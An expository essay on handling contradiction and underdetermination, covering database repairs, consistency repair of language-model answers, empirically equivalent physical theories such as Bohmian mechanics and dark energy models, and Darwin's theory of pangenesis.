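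A database can also contradict itself, for instance when a company merges two sets of records. In 1999 Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed a way to use one without deciding which records are wrong. They defined a repair as a database that meets the constraints and differs as little as possible from the original, and a *consistent answer* as one that holds in every repair. Suppose that researchers keep a table of ringed birds, in which each ring should have one colour:

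| Ring | Colour |
|---|---|
| 17 | White |
| 17 | Black |
| 18 | White |
| 19 | White |

There are two repairs, each of which deletes one of the rows for ring 17. If someone asks which birds are white, the consistent answer is 18 and 19. With twenty rings like number 17 there would be 2^20 repairs, or 1,048,576 again, which is too many to check for every question. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki showed that some kinds of question and constraint don't require checking every repair. They rewrite the question so that a single search of the contradictory table gives the consistent answer. Here, the rewritten question asks for rings that have a white entry and no entry of any other colour. For some other questions, no fast method is known.

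Keeping only the beliefs that all repairs share removes far too much from a belief set, but it works here because the table is a belief base. The table does not contain "if ring 18 is white, ring 17 is white", so the conflict over ring 17 does not affect ring 18.

But a consistent answer can still be false. If someone typed "white" for ring 18 by mistake, bird 18 still appears among the consistent answers because no other row contradicts the entry. The repairs can also share a mistake. In the swan example, all four imply that exactly one of the original beliefs is false, but if the bird is really a Norwegian raven, two of those beliefs are false.

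### Repairing a language model's answers

Language models also give contradictory answers, and programmers have used similar methods to correct them. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a language model that gives a confidence score with each answer, whether 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true. They also collected 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish".

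Their system gives each answer a weight based on Macaw's confidence, and gives each rule its own weight. A weighted satisfiability solver then looks for the assignment of true and false that minimizes the total weight of the answers it overrules and the rules it breaks. Kassner and colleagues also tried giving Macaw three related earlier answers before each new question. For example, it wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but got this right after being given the answer that a swallow is not a fish.

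| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of true statements the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Consistency is the percentage of applicable rules that the answers obey.

Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The solver improved accuracy because many of the false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", clashed with a lot of correct answers. For example, Macaw accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, because Macaw also accepted that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

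The same mechanism can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linked these features to cats. Together, these rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver reversed it.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a method that uses a second language model instead of handwritten rules to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. For example, a language model may name Tbilisi as the most likely capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. The second model detects a contradiction, and a solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the first model's next candidate.

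On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of one version of Macaw from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. When Mitchell and colleagues used the handwritten rules instead, the answers were more consistent, at 93.4, but less accurate, at 86.2.

Both systems need some outside knowledge of the truth. In ConCoRD, a number between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the original answers get relative to the logical connections. At 0, only consistency would matter. Mitchell and colleagues chose the number by trying values on questions whose answers they knew, and Kassner and colleagues set the weights of their rules similarly.

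#### The swan with confidence weights

Suppose the bird really is a Swedish swan, so the rule about European swans is false, but a language model is more confident in the rule than in the bird's origin. BeliefBank penalizes overruling an answer in proportion to the model's confidence in it. ConCoRD instead multiplies together the odds, which are the confidence divided by one minus the confidence.

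| Belief | Really true? | Confidence | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird is a swan | Yes | 0.90 | 9 |
| The bird comes from Sweden | Yes | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Sweden is part of Europe | Yes | 0.99 | 99 |
| All European swans are white | No | 0.95 | 19 |

If the solver has to accept that the bird is black and may not break the logic, the repair with the lowest penalty under either scheme is to reject the bird's origin. This keeps the confident error and discards the true belief. The resulting beliefs are consistent, but they imply a new falsehood, that the bird comes from outside Europe.

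More black birds would strengthen the case against the rule, but the number needed to overturn it depends on how the confidences are combined. With two black birds and the same confidences, adding the penalties gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for rejecting both origins and 0.95 for rejecting the rule, so the solver correctly rejects the rule. Multiplying the odds gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against 19, so the rule stays. Overturning it this way would take eight birds, since 1.5^7 is about 17 and 1.5^8 is about 26. Both calculations assume that the origins are independent, so if the same unreliable dealer supplied all the birds, eight would be much weaker evidence than eight from independent sources.

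In practice, neither system would detect the conflict. ConCoRD compares answers two at a time, and most of BeliefBank's rules connect one statement to one other. Any four of the five statements about the black swan can be true together, so comparing them in pairs won't reveal the conflict.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, deal with this by asking a language model whether a whole set of claims is consistent. If it is not, their program repeatedly splits the set to find a smallest group of claims that cannot all be true. Like Reiter, they then look for a small set of claims that includes at least one from each such group, and delete it. On collections of 24 to 32 claims with a few contradictions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept when asked to fix the collection in one go, and 97% with their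 method. On an easier test, asking it directly worked slightly better.

They gave full marks for any of the smallest repairs, so a program that deleted the true claim of a contradictory pair could score as well as one that deleted the false claim. That is reasonable in a test of repairing contradictions, but the scores don't measure whether the remaining claims are true. He and his colleagues warn that deleting claims automatically could suppress evidence that is correct but in the minority.

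Designers can also decide in advance which beliefs a system gives up first. In the repair method of *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language model that contradicts itself first changes or weakens its newest answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. This leaves most answers alone, but an early mistake can force later, correct answers to change.

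### How language models revise their answers

Without a solver, a language model has to revise its own answers when the evidence changes. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave small language models a short logic problem, changed one premise, and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the original problems correctly but only 47% of the changed ones. When it had been right at first and the answer should have changed, it kept the old answer 60% of the time, as did the larger Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini, which is about the same size as Qwen3-4B, answered 95% correctly before the change and 85% after.

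Qwen3-1.7B had no trouble when the new premise supported the statement in question. It failed every time Dhanda removed a supporting premise or added one that refuted the statement. It was bad at giving beliefs up, the part of revision that AGM theory is mainly about. But Dhanda tested each language model on only 20 or 30 problems, and all the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

Some weaknesses seem to shrink with scale. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable base models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) includes tests of whether language models combine the same evidence consistently, for example when its order changes. On one of these measures, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by about 0.26 decibels and Claude Opus 5 by about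 0.55. Ten decibels is a tenfold change in the odds, so an error of 0.55 turns a probability of 50% into about 53%.

Consistency of this kind does not stop someone from clinging to an opinion. People who respond only to evidence cannot predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they should have changed them already. *Martingale Score* (2025) used this idea to test language models and found that models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 tended to become more convinced of their initial views, whether they reasoned step by step or debated.

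The opposite mistake is to accept new information too readily, which the AGM postulates encourage by always including the new belief in the revised set. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that consulting an outside tool tended to help a language model when it had given the correct answer a low probability, and to harm it when it had given that answer a high one. The researchers suggest that a model should keep a strong belief unless it expects the tool to offer stronger support. This is good advice if the model's confidence is a fair guide to how often it is right, but it would also protect a confident mistake like the rule that all swans are white.

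## Rival theories with the same predictions

The woman with the black swan can look for a ring on its leg, and an engineer with a faulty circuit can measure the output of X1. For some rival theories in physics, no such test seems to exist. They contradict one another about what can't be observed but are *empirically equivalent*, meaning they make the same predictions about everything that can. The best-known examples come from physics, and they differ in how exactly the predictions match and how much depends on that match.

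### A universe at rest or in motion

Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background in which every body is either really at rest or really moving. He thought the universe as a whole was at rest in it, but he saw that nobody could check this using his laws of motion.

If every body in the universe had an extra constant velocity v, its position at time t would be x + vt instead of x. Newton's second law would still hold, because it relates forces to accelerations, and a constant velocity adds nothing to any acceleration. His law of gravity would also hold, because it depends only on the distances between bodies, and vt cancels when we subtract one position from another. The planets, the tides and every clock and ruler would therefore behave in the same way whatever v is.

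We can add to Newton's mechanics the claim that the universe is at rest, or that it is moving at some constant velocity, such as 10 kilometres per second in a given direction. The resulting theories contradict one another but make identical predictions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the example famous in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, which defends a view he called *constructive empiricism*.

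According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true, including those nobody has observed yet. Accepting a theory means believing it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A constructive empiricist can use Newton's mechanics to send a probe to Jupiter without having an opinion about absolute velocity.

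He recommends this caution because empirical adequacy is the least we need to believe to make full use of a theory, so believing more adds risk and gains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a common mistake to think he recommends it because theories have empirically equivalent rivals.

Critics reply that a theory could also fit everything observed so far and be wrong about tomorrow, so the constructive empiricist is already taking the kind of risk he warns against. Van Fraassen accepts this but says the risk is smaller. Critics also object to where he draws the line between observable and unobservable. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable because a person who travelled there could see them, but not electrons, because nobody could ever see one. Yet he lets us infer a mouse from droppings and scratching noises, and tells us to stay neutral about an electron that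 has left a carefully measured track in a cloud chamber. This objection seems stronger, because the evidence for the electron may be much better than the evidence for the mouse.

### Particles that always have a position

More people care what atoms are like than how fast the whole universe is moving. Quantum mechanics describes a particle such as an electron with a wave function ψ, which has a value at every point in space and changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The squared size of ψ at a point, |ψ|², gives the probability of finding the particle near that point. On the *Copenhagen interpretation*, the most popular account of what this means, an electron generally has no definite position until someone measures it.

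Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952, gives every particle a definite position Q at all times. The wave function still obeys the Schrödinger equation, but it also steers the particle. For a single particle of mass m, the *guidance equation* is

dQ/dt = (ħ/m) · Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where the right-hand side is worked out at the particle's position. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the rate at which ψ changes from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part, since the values of ψ are complex numbers.

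The theory needs one more assumption, that at some moment the particles in a large collection with the same ψ are spread out in proportion to |ψ|². They then stay that way, for the following reasons:

1. The Schrödinger equation implies that ∂|ψ|²/∂t = −∇·j, where j = (ħ/m) · Im(ψ\*∇ψ) and ψ\* is the complex conjugate of ψ. In words, |ψ|² in a region falls only by as much as flows out of it.
2. Since ψ\*∇ψ equals |ψ|² times ∇ψ/ψ, the flow j is |ψ|² times the velocity in the guidance equation, which we can call u.
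3. Particles do not appear or vanish, so a crowd of them with density ρ and velocity u obeys ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu).

The density of particles and |ψ|² therefore change according to the same equation, so if they are equal at one time, they are always equal. For example, a bell-shaped wave function in empty space spreads out, and the guidance equation moves each particle away from the centre at a speed proportional to its distance from the centre. A particle that starts one standard deviation from the centre is still one standard deviation away after the bell has doubled in width, so the density of particles still matches |ψ|².

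This is enough to reproduce the standard predictions, because an experimenter reads every result from the position of something, such as a dot on a screen or a pointer on a dial. The particles in the screen and the dial follow the guidance equation too, so dots and pointers turn up at each position as often as |ψ|² implies. In the two-slit experiment, each electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both, and the dots build up into the usual stripes.

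A drawback of Bohmian mechanics is that when several particles share a wave function, the velocity of each can depend on where all the others are at that instant, however far away. Versions that match the predictions of relativity usually add a fact about which distant events happen at the same time. Nobody could detect this fact, just as nobody could detect Newton's absolute rest.

The rival accounts of the quantum world may not make exactly the same predictions. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, calls them the only interesting real example of theories that no evidence could separate, but a tentative one, because experiments might tell some of them apart. In 2019 Siddhant Das and Detlef Dürr used Bohmian mechanics to calculate when particles should reach a detector, a question for which standard quantum mechanics has no agreed formula. Physicists dispute whether any real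 detector could show a difference between the two theories.

In 2025 *Nature* asked more than 1,100 researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured. The Copenhagen interpretation came first with 36%, according to The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree What It Means* (2025). Gizmodo reports that 17% chose approaches in which ψ represents information, 15% chose many worlds, in which every possible outcome happens, and 7% chose Bohmian mechanics.

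Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that almost half of the experimental physicists surveyed chose the Copenhagen interpretation, compared with 33% of the theorists. The physicist Časlav Brukner attributed Copenhagen's lead to its usefulness in everyday work. That is a good reason to use it, but little reason to think that electrons lack definite positions, because Bohmian mechanics, in which they always have them, predicts the same results.

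### Two futures for the universe

In the third case the predictions are not quite identical, and the rivals disagree about whether the universe will collapse.

The expansion of the universe has been speeding up. Cosmologists call whatever is responsible *dark energy* and describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is constant, the density is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the size of the universe relative to today, so a = 0.5 when galaxies were half as far apart as they are now. If w = −1, the exponent is zero and the density never changes. This is Einstein's cosmological constant, Λ, which is part of the standard theory of cosmology. If w = −0.75, the density falls to about 59% of its former value each time distances double.

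To test whether w changes, cosmologists usually assume that it follows a straight line in a:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Today a = 1, so w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ measures how much w differed in the past. The cosmological constant corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, is on a telescope in Arizona and maps the positions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times. In 2025 the DESI team combined data on about 14 million galaxies with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and with one of three collections of exploding stars. *The alternative scalar field dark sector of the Universe*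 (2026) lists the results:

| Supernova collection | w₀ | wₐ | Preference over Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | −0.838 | −0.62 | 2.8σ |
| Union3 | −0.667 | −1.09 | 3.8σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, year 5 | −0.752 | −0.86 | 4.2σ |

If w were always −1 and astronomers had estimated their errors correctly, a 2.8σ preference would occur by chance about once in 200 tries and a 4.2σ preference about once in 37,000.

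The evidence has shifted since then. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data published in August, notes that two of the three collections now give less than 3σ. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) puts the preference at about 3σ from DESI and the CMB without supernovae. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to changing dark energy. In November, the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey did not quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

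The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) calls the evidence "intriguing but not yet conclusive", which seems fair while the answer depends so much on which supernovae astronomers include. DESI has observed 47 million galaxies and quasars, according to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026). The first dark energy results from its full five-year survey are expected in 2027, according to SOMMA's *DESI Completes Planned 3D Map of the Universe and Continues Exploring*. The question of whether w has changed is therefore a case of transient underdetermination.

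If w does change, the simplest explanation is a scalar field, a quantity φ with a single value at each point, as temperature has. Its potential V(φ) is the energy density that goes with each value, and φ tends to move towards lower V, like a ball rolling down a hill. Two candidates are the *hilltop* model and the *pseudo-Nambu–Goldstone boson* (pNGB) model, named after a type of particle. With suitable constants V₀ and f, we can write them as

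- hilltop: V = V₀(1 − φ²/4f²)
- pNGB: V = (V₀/2)(1 + cos(φ/f)) = V₀(1 − φ²/4f² + φ⁴/48f⁴ − …)

The first two terms are the same. The next one hardly matters while φ is small:

| φ/f | Hilltop V/V₀ | pNGB V/V₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| 0.3 | 0.9775 | 0.9777 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.292 |
| 3.14 | −1.47 | 0 |

Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, argue that the dark energy field can have moved only a short way down the hill, because w has stayed close to −1 for most of the period that astronomers can study. The hilltop and pNGB models can therefore make arbitrarily similar predictions for w₀ and wₐ. But in the hilltop model the potential eventually becomes negative, and the universe stops expanding and collapses, while in the pNGB model the field settles at the bottom of a valley and the universe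 keeps expanding without accelerating.

*The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) points out that the lines fitted to DESI's data fall below −1 in the past. With the third pair of values in the table of DESI results, w was about −1.18 when a was 0.5. A field like these can never have w below −1, because w is (K − V)/(K + V), where K is its kinetic energy and V its potential energy, and K cannot be negative. This does not refute the two models, because their w stays near −1 for a long time and then rises, and a straight line that follows the late rise will pass below −1 earlier. But w₀ and wₐ can therefore be a poor description of the field's past behaviour.

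Wolf and Read call the choice between the two models permanently underdetermined, in the sense used by the philosopher J. Brian Pitts. One of his examples is the photon. Experiments could rule out any particular nonzero mass for it, but if they never detect a mass, they can never distinguish a massless photon from one whose mass is below the experimental limit.

Better data from DESI would do little to decide between the models. If measurements cannot distinguish w from −1, a scalar field that has barely moved will also fit. If w has changed, Λ is refuted, but many different potentials remain. Whether the universe eventually collapses may decide between the models, but no one alive now can observe that.

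Constructive empiricists can't avoid choosing between theories of dark energy. In the other two cases they can believe the shared predictions and ignore the rest, but a collapse of the universe would be an observable event. An empirically adequate theory of dark energy therefore has to get the fate of the universe right, so a constructive empiricist who wants one faces the same choice as everyone else.

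### Recipes for making rivals

A few examples from physics do not show that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. To close that gap, some philosophers have offered recipes that turn any theory T into one. André Kukla proposed several:

- T is right about everything observable, but T is false.
- The world behaves as T implies while someone is observing it, and in some other way when nobody is.
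- Powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true.

In another of his stories, our universe has a perfect copy that runs on a machine, which its makers sometimes switch off for repairs.

A theorem that the logician William Craig proved in 1953 seems to offer a more respectable way to construct rival theories with the same predictions. It applies to a theory whose consequences a computer could list one by one and whose vocabulary is divided into words for observable things and words for unobservable ones. Craig showed how to write axioms for a second theory that has exactly the same consequences about observable things but never mentions the unobservable ones.

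He built each axiom by repeating a sentence. If the fifth consequence on the list uses only observational words, the new theory takes as an axiom that sentence written five times and joined by "and". Repeating a sentence does not change its content, so the axioms imply every observational consequence on the list. To check whether a given sentence is an axiom, anyone can count the repetitions, run the list to that number, and see whether the sentence there is the one repeated. Without some such check, nobody could tell which sentences were the theory's axioms.

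But the Craig version of a theory is not really a rival to it. If Newton's theory is true, its Craig version is also true, because it contains only part of what Newton's theory implies. The two contradict each other only if one adds to the Craig version the claim that Newton's theory is false, which is Kukla's first recipe. The Craig version is also useless for research, because it usually has infinitely many axioms and one needs the original theory to generate them.

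The philosopher Kyle Stanford divides the recipes into two kinds. Those that work for any theory, like Kukla's, are versions of Descartes's demon, which poses no special problem for science. Others start from a particular theory and add something to it, as van Fraassen did with absolute velocity. Stanford replies that the theory itself implies there could be no evidence for the addition, so the sensible response is to leave it out. If the universe really is moving at 10 kilometres per second, someone who believed Newton's mechanics and had no view on absolute velocity would have made no mistake.

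Tulodziecki points out that the only recipes certain to work for every theory also threaten everyday knowledge, while the rivals that would specifically threaten science have to be found one at a time. That seems right, but it gives no reason to dismiss the other two physical cases. Bohmian mechanics uses the positions of particles to explain why experiments have definite results, so one can't simply leave them out. The different shapes of the potential matter too, because they determine what happens to the universe.

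### Whether equivalence lasts

Two theories that make the same predictions now may make different ones later. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued this in 1991 from three facts that most philosophers accept: what counts as observable changes as people invent instruments, a theory makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, and those assumptions change over time.

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed through an ether, and many took the ether to be at rest in absolute space. With that auxiliary assumption, versions of Newton's theory that differed only about absolute velocity no longer made the same predictions, since a moving Earth should measure different speeds of light in different directions. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and did not find it. Einstein later dropped absolute rest from physics.

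Defenders of underdetermination have two answers. One is to compare larger units, either a theory packaged with all its auxiliary assumptions or even a whole system of belief about the world. Changing the auxiliaries can change a theory's predictions, but it cannot end the equivalence of two such packages, because the auxiliaries are part of them. However, nobody has produced two complete systems of the world to compare, so defenders who give this answer lose the short, convincing examples that made the problem look serious.

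The other answer is that a theory may have different rivals at different times. If there is always some rival with the same predictions, anyone deciding whether to believe the current theory faces the problem, even though the predictions of each pair eventually diverge. This argument is logically sound, but it needs evidence that new rivals will keep appearing.

Wolf and Read think the observations relevant to dark energy will almost certainly stay as limited as they are now. Astronomers can measure how the universe expands and how structures in it grow, but Wolf and Read compare working out what dark energy is from these measurements to working out a liquid's molecular structure from its viscosity. They add that signs of anything further, such as a new force, would require more complicated theories with more adjustable parts, so even more rivals would fit the evidence.

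Predictions that something will never be measured have often been wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and within thirty years physicists were determining it from starlight. Still, the hilltop and pNGB models are unusually hard to tell apart by measurement, because one can adjust their constants to bring their predictions closer together each time the measurements improve.

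### Whether equal predictions mean equal support

Laudan and Leplin's second argument is that even if two theories made the same predictions, this would not give them equal support. A theory's predictions can come true without supporting it. The hypothesis that coffee cures colds predicts that someone who drinks coffee for several days will get over their cold, but their recovery is hardly evidence for the hypothesis, because colds clear up anyway.

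Evidence can also support a theory that does not predict it. Their example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water. In their view, atomic theory did not imply this motion, but the motion supported statistical mechanics, the wider theory of how large numbers of particles behave, and so indirectly supported atomic theory. Evidence might therefore favor one of two empirically equivalent theories if only that one belongs to a successful wider theory.

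Samir Okasha objected in 1997 that this argument combines two principles that cannot both be right:

- If evidence supports a claim, it also supports any theory that implies the claim.
- If evidence supports a theory, it also supports whatever the theory implies.

Suppose the jittering of tiny grains in water supports the claim that water consists of molecules. The theory "water consists of molecules and there is life on Mars" implies that claim. By the first principle, evidence for a claim also supports any theory that implies it, so the jittering supports this theory. By the second, evidence for a theory also supports whatever the theory implies, so the jittering supports the claim that there is life on Mars. By the same reasoning, it would support any claim.

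A numerical example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the probability of molecules is initially 0.5, the probability of life on Mars is 0.1, and the two are unrelated. Observing the grains then raises the probability of molecules to 0.9. The probability of "molecules and life on Mars" rises from 0.05 to 0.09, but the probability of "no molecules and life on Mars" falls from 0.05 to 0.01, so the probability of life on Mars stays at 0.1. Evidence for one consequence of a theory supports another only when the theory gives a reason to connect them, as atomic theory does when it explains both heat and Brownian motion. With that restriction, Laudan and Leplin's main point still holds.

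John Earman replied in 1993 that they had not said which method of weighing evidence they meant. He preferred a Bayesian method, under which observations that two theories predict equally well never change the odds between them, just as observations before the date t never change the odds between green and grue. If two theories are empirically equivalent, no possible observation can change the odds between them.

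All the indirect support must therefore be counted in the starting odds, and people can reasonably disagree about how much weight it deserves. Someone impressed by relativity may give Bohmian mechanics low odds because it includes a hidden fact about which events are simultaneous, while someone who thinks a theory should explain why experiments have definite results may give it high odds.

### One theory in two forms

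John Norton suspects that many supposedly rival theories are not rivals. His 2008 paper considers cases where someone can prove, in an argument short enough to publish, that two theories have the same observable consequences. Such a proof normally works by translating one theory into the other, and if the translation is that easy, the two may be, in words that Wolf and Read quote, "merely variant formulations of the same theory". For example, a city map in miles and another in kilometres give the same distance to the station in different units.

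When one theory has something extra that the translation ignores, Norton thinks the extra part is probably superfluous. That fits absolute velocity well but Bohmian mechanics less well, even though the proof above took only three steps, because an unmeasured electron has a definite position in Bohmian mechanics and not in the usual account. People who doubt that these extra positions are needed will side with Norton, but the short proof alone does not show that they are superfluous.

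Earman agreed that absolute velocity was a dull example, since all the versions describe the same space, time and kinds of motion. He offered a better one, a form of Newton's theory of gravity now known as *Newton–Cartan theory*, after the mathematician Élie Cartan. In Newton's version, a falling body obeys

d²x/dt² = −∇Φ

where Φ is the gravitational potential, and the right-hand side is a force (per unit of mass) that pulls the body off the straight path it would otherwise follow. Newton–Cartan theory moves the term across:

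d²x/dt² + ∇Φ = 0

The ∇Φ term is now part of the geometry, and the equation describes a body that has no force acting on it and follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. The two theories predict the same orbits, but gravity is a force in only one of them.

The translation is not perfectly reversible, although it moves only one term and so looks like an ideal case for Norton. Suppose that everything in the universe were falling in one direction with the same acceleration. Nobody inside could tell. In Newton's version, this is a different situation from one with no such fall, whereas Newton–Cartan theory describes both with the same curved spacetime. One can therefore calculate the curvature from the force, but not a unique force from the curvature. Norton could reply that the difference is as superfluous as absolute velocity, and here he would have a good case. But dropping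 it favours the curved version, so it looks more like choosing between two theories than recognising that they were always the same.

Earman's other example is harder to explain away. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. If space expands fast enough, for instance, light from beyond a certain distance never reaches an observer. An infinite universe and a finite one much larger than that distance would then look the same to everyone in them. These are plainly different universes, so Norton's reply does not apply.

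General relativity attributes gravity to the curvature of spacetime. Two other theories use the same equations of motion, but one attributes gravity to torsion, a kind of twisting, and the other to non-metricity, which roughly means that lengths change as one moves them around. In *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle*, Mancini, Tino and Capozziello (2025) ask whether these are real alternatives or reformulations of the same theory. They argue that only general relativity has to assume that gravity and inertia are the same thing, so an experiment that found a violation of this principle might distinguish between the theories. If they are right, theories with the same equations of motion can still make different predictions.

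Earman thought a few such examples were enough to raise the worry that only a lack of imagination keeps us from seeing them everywhere. Most philosophers of science disagree, because all the convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics. Philip Kitcher replied "give us a rival explanation", and said he would then consider whether it was serious enough to shake his confidence. This policy is reasonable in biology or geology, where nobody has found an empirically equivalent rival to the theory of evolution or plate tectonics, but it doesn't help in cosmology, where physicists have already published many rivals.

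### Three ways to respond

Norton's argument does not apply to Wolf and Read's hilltop and pNGB models. The two models' predictions are not exactly the same, so the models cannot be one theory in two forms. Wolf and Read consider three other responses, which they adapt from earlier work on exact equivalence.

*Discrimination* means finding a reason to prefer one of the rivals. Their example is inflation, the extremely rapid expansion that many cosmologists think took place in the universe's first fraction of a second. Hundreds of scalar fields could have driven it, and their predictions can also be as close together as anyone likes. But physicists have detected one fundamental scalar field, the Higgs field. If it could have caused inflation, that would be a strong reason to choose it over fields invented for the purpose. The simplest version fails because it makes the early universe far too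 lumpy. A version in which the Higgs field interacts directly with gravity fits the observations, and it predicts gravitational waves that future observations could detect. The evidence for the Higgs field comes from particle colliders, so this is the sort of indirect support that Laudan and Leplin described.

An *overarching theory* contains the rivals as special cases, as modern quantum mechanics contains its earlier matrix and wave versions. For inflation, physicists have written down the most general equation that fits some basic assumptions, with adjustable functions that turn it into different models. Wolf and Read find this equation useful for calculation but don't think it solves the problem, because it is in effect a compact list of the rivals. It is also valid only during inflation, and it leaves out details that matter for how inflation ended and filled the universe with matter.

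The *common core* is what the rivals share, which one can treat as a theory in its own right. They think that this works for dark energy. For a great many scalar fields, including the hilltop and pNGB models, the potential is close to

V = V₀ ± ½m²φ²

over the short distance that the field has moved, where m acts as the field's mass. Current data cannot reveal anything beyond these two terms. Wolf and Read argue that cosmologists lose nothing by working with this theory, just as engineers lose nothing by treating water as a continuous fluid. It also survives if any one of the detailed models turns out to be flawed. They admit that it covers only the simplest scalar fields, and that adding another theory to the pile doesn't reduce the number of rivals unless there is also a reason, such as simplicity, to prefer it.

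The comparison with water also shows the limits of this response. Some physicists around 1900 regarded atoms as dispensable, until Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion persuaded most of them that atoms were real. The engineers' theory of fluids had worked well for designing pipes, but it was no guide to whether atoms exist.

The common core has the same weakness in predicting the fate of the universe. If V₀ − ½m²φ² is exactly right for every value of φ, it is the hilltop potential and implies a collapse. If it is only an approximation near the top of the hill, which is all the data justify, it implies nothing about what happens further down. The theory is a sensible choice for describing the universe so far, but predicting whether the universe will collapse would require independent evidence about the field, such as physicists have for the Higgs.

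## Darwin on heredity and the theories nobody had thought of

Philip Kitcher was willing to doubt a theory once someone had produced a serious rival to it, but Kyle Stanford worries more about rivals that nobody has thought of. His main evidence is the work of three nineteenth-century biologists, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, whose theories of heredity fitted the evidence of the day but were wrong. Stanford argues that the ideas that later replaced their theories never occurred to them.

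### Darwin's gemmules

Darwin published his theory, *pangenesis*, in 1868. He supposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells. A child receives them from its parents, and they direct its growth. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, list what Darwin hoped to explain in this way:

- *Children resemble their parents* because they receive gemmules from their parents' bodies.
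- *Parents pass on changes they acquire during life*, as Darwin believed, because a changed part throws off changed gemmules.
- *An ancestor's trait can reappear* because gemmules can lie dormant for generations.
- *Some animals regrow lost limbs* because gemmules gather at the wound.

In this theory the parent's body causes the child's. A father's nose throws off gemmules, which build a similar nose in the child. Darwin overlooked the possibility that both noses have a common cause, the hereditary material that the father got from his own parents and passed on. The father's nose would then have no influence on the child's, just as playing violent games may have no influence on aggression if bullying causes both.

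In November 1875, Galton sent Darwin an essay that set out a common-cause theory. Darwin replied on 7 November that he could only "here & there conjecture" where they differed. He also could not see how Galton explained the origin of the "innumerable gemmules" that a male animal's reproductive cells contain over its lifetime. Darwin thought they came from the rest of the body, though he had told Galton on 4 November that he was revising his chapter to allow that gemmules probably also multiplied in the reproductive organs.

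This is fairly good evidence that Darwin had not grasped the alternative, though he also complained, with some justification, that Galton had not defined his terms. By the end of the century, one writer on heredity argued that Darwin had seen the possibility and was anxious to rule it out by experiment. If so, it is odd that he did not recognise it when Galton sent it to him.

### Galton's stirp and Weismann's germ-plasm

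Galton tested pangenesis on rabbits. He transfused blood from another kind of rabbit into silver-grey rabbits, bred from them, and repeated this for two more generations. The young stayed pure silver-grey, so he concluded that the blood did not carry many gemmules. Galton also pointed out in *A Theory of Heredity* that if gemmules passed freely between a mother and her unborn child, people would take after their mother's mother far more than their other grandparents.

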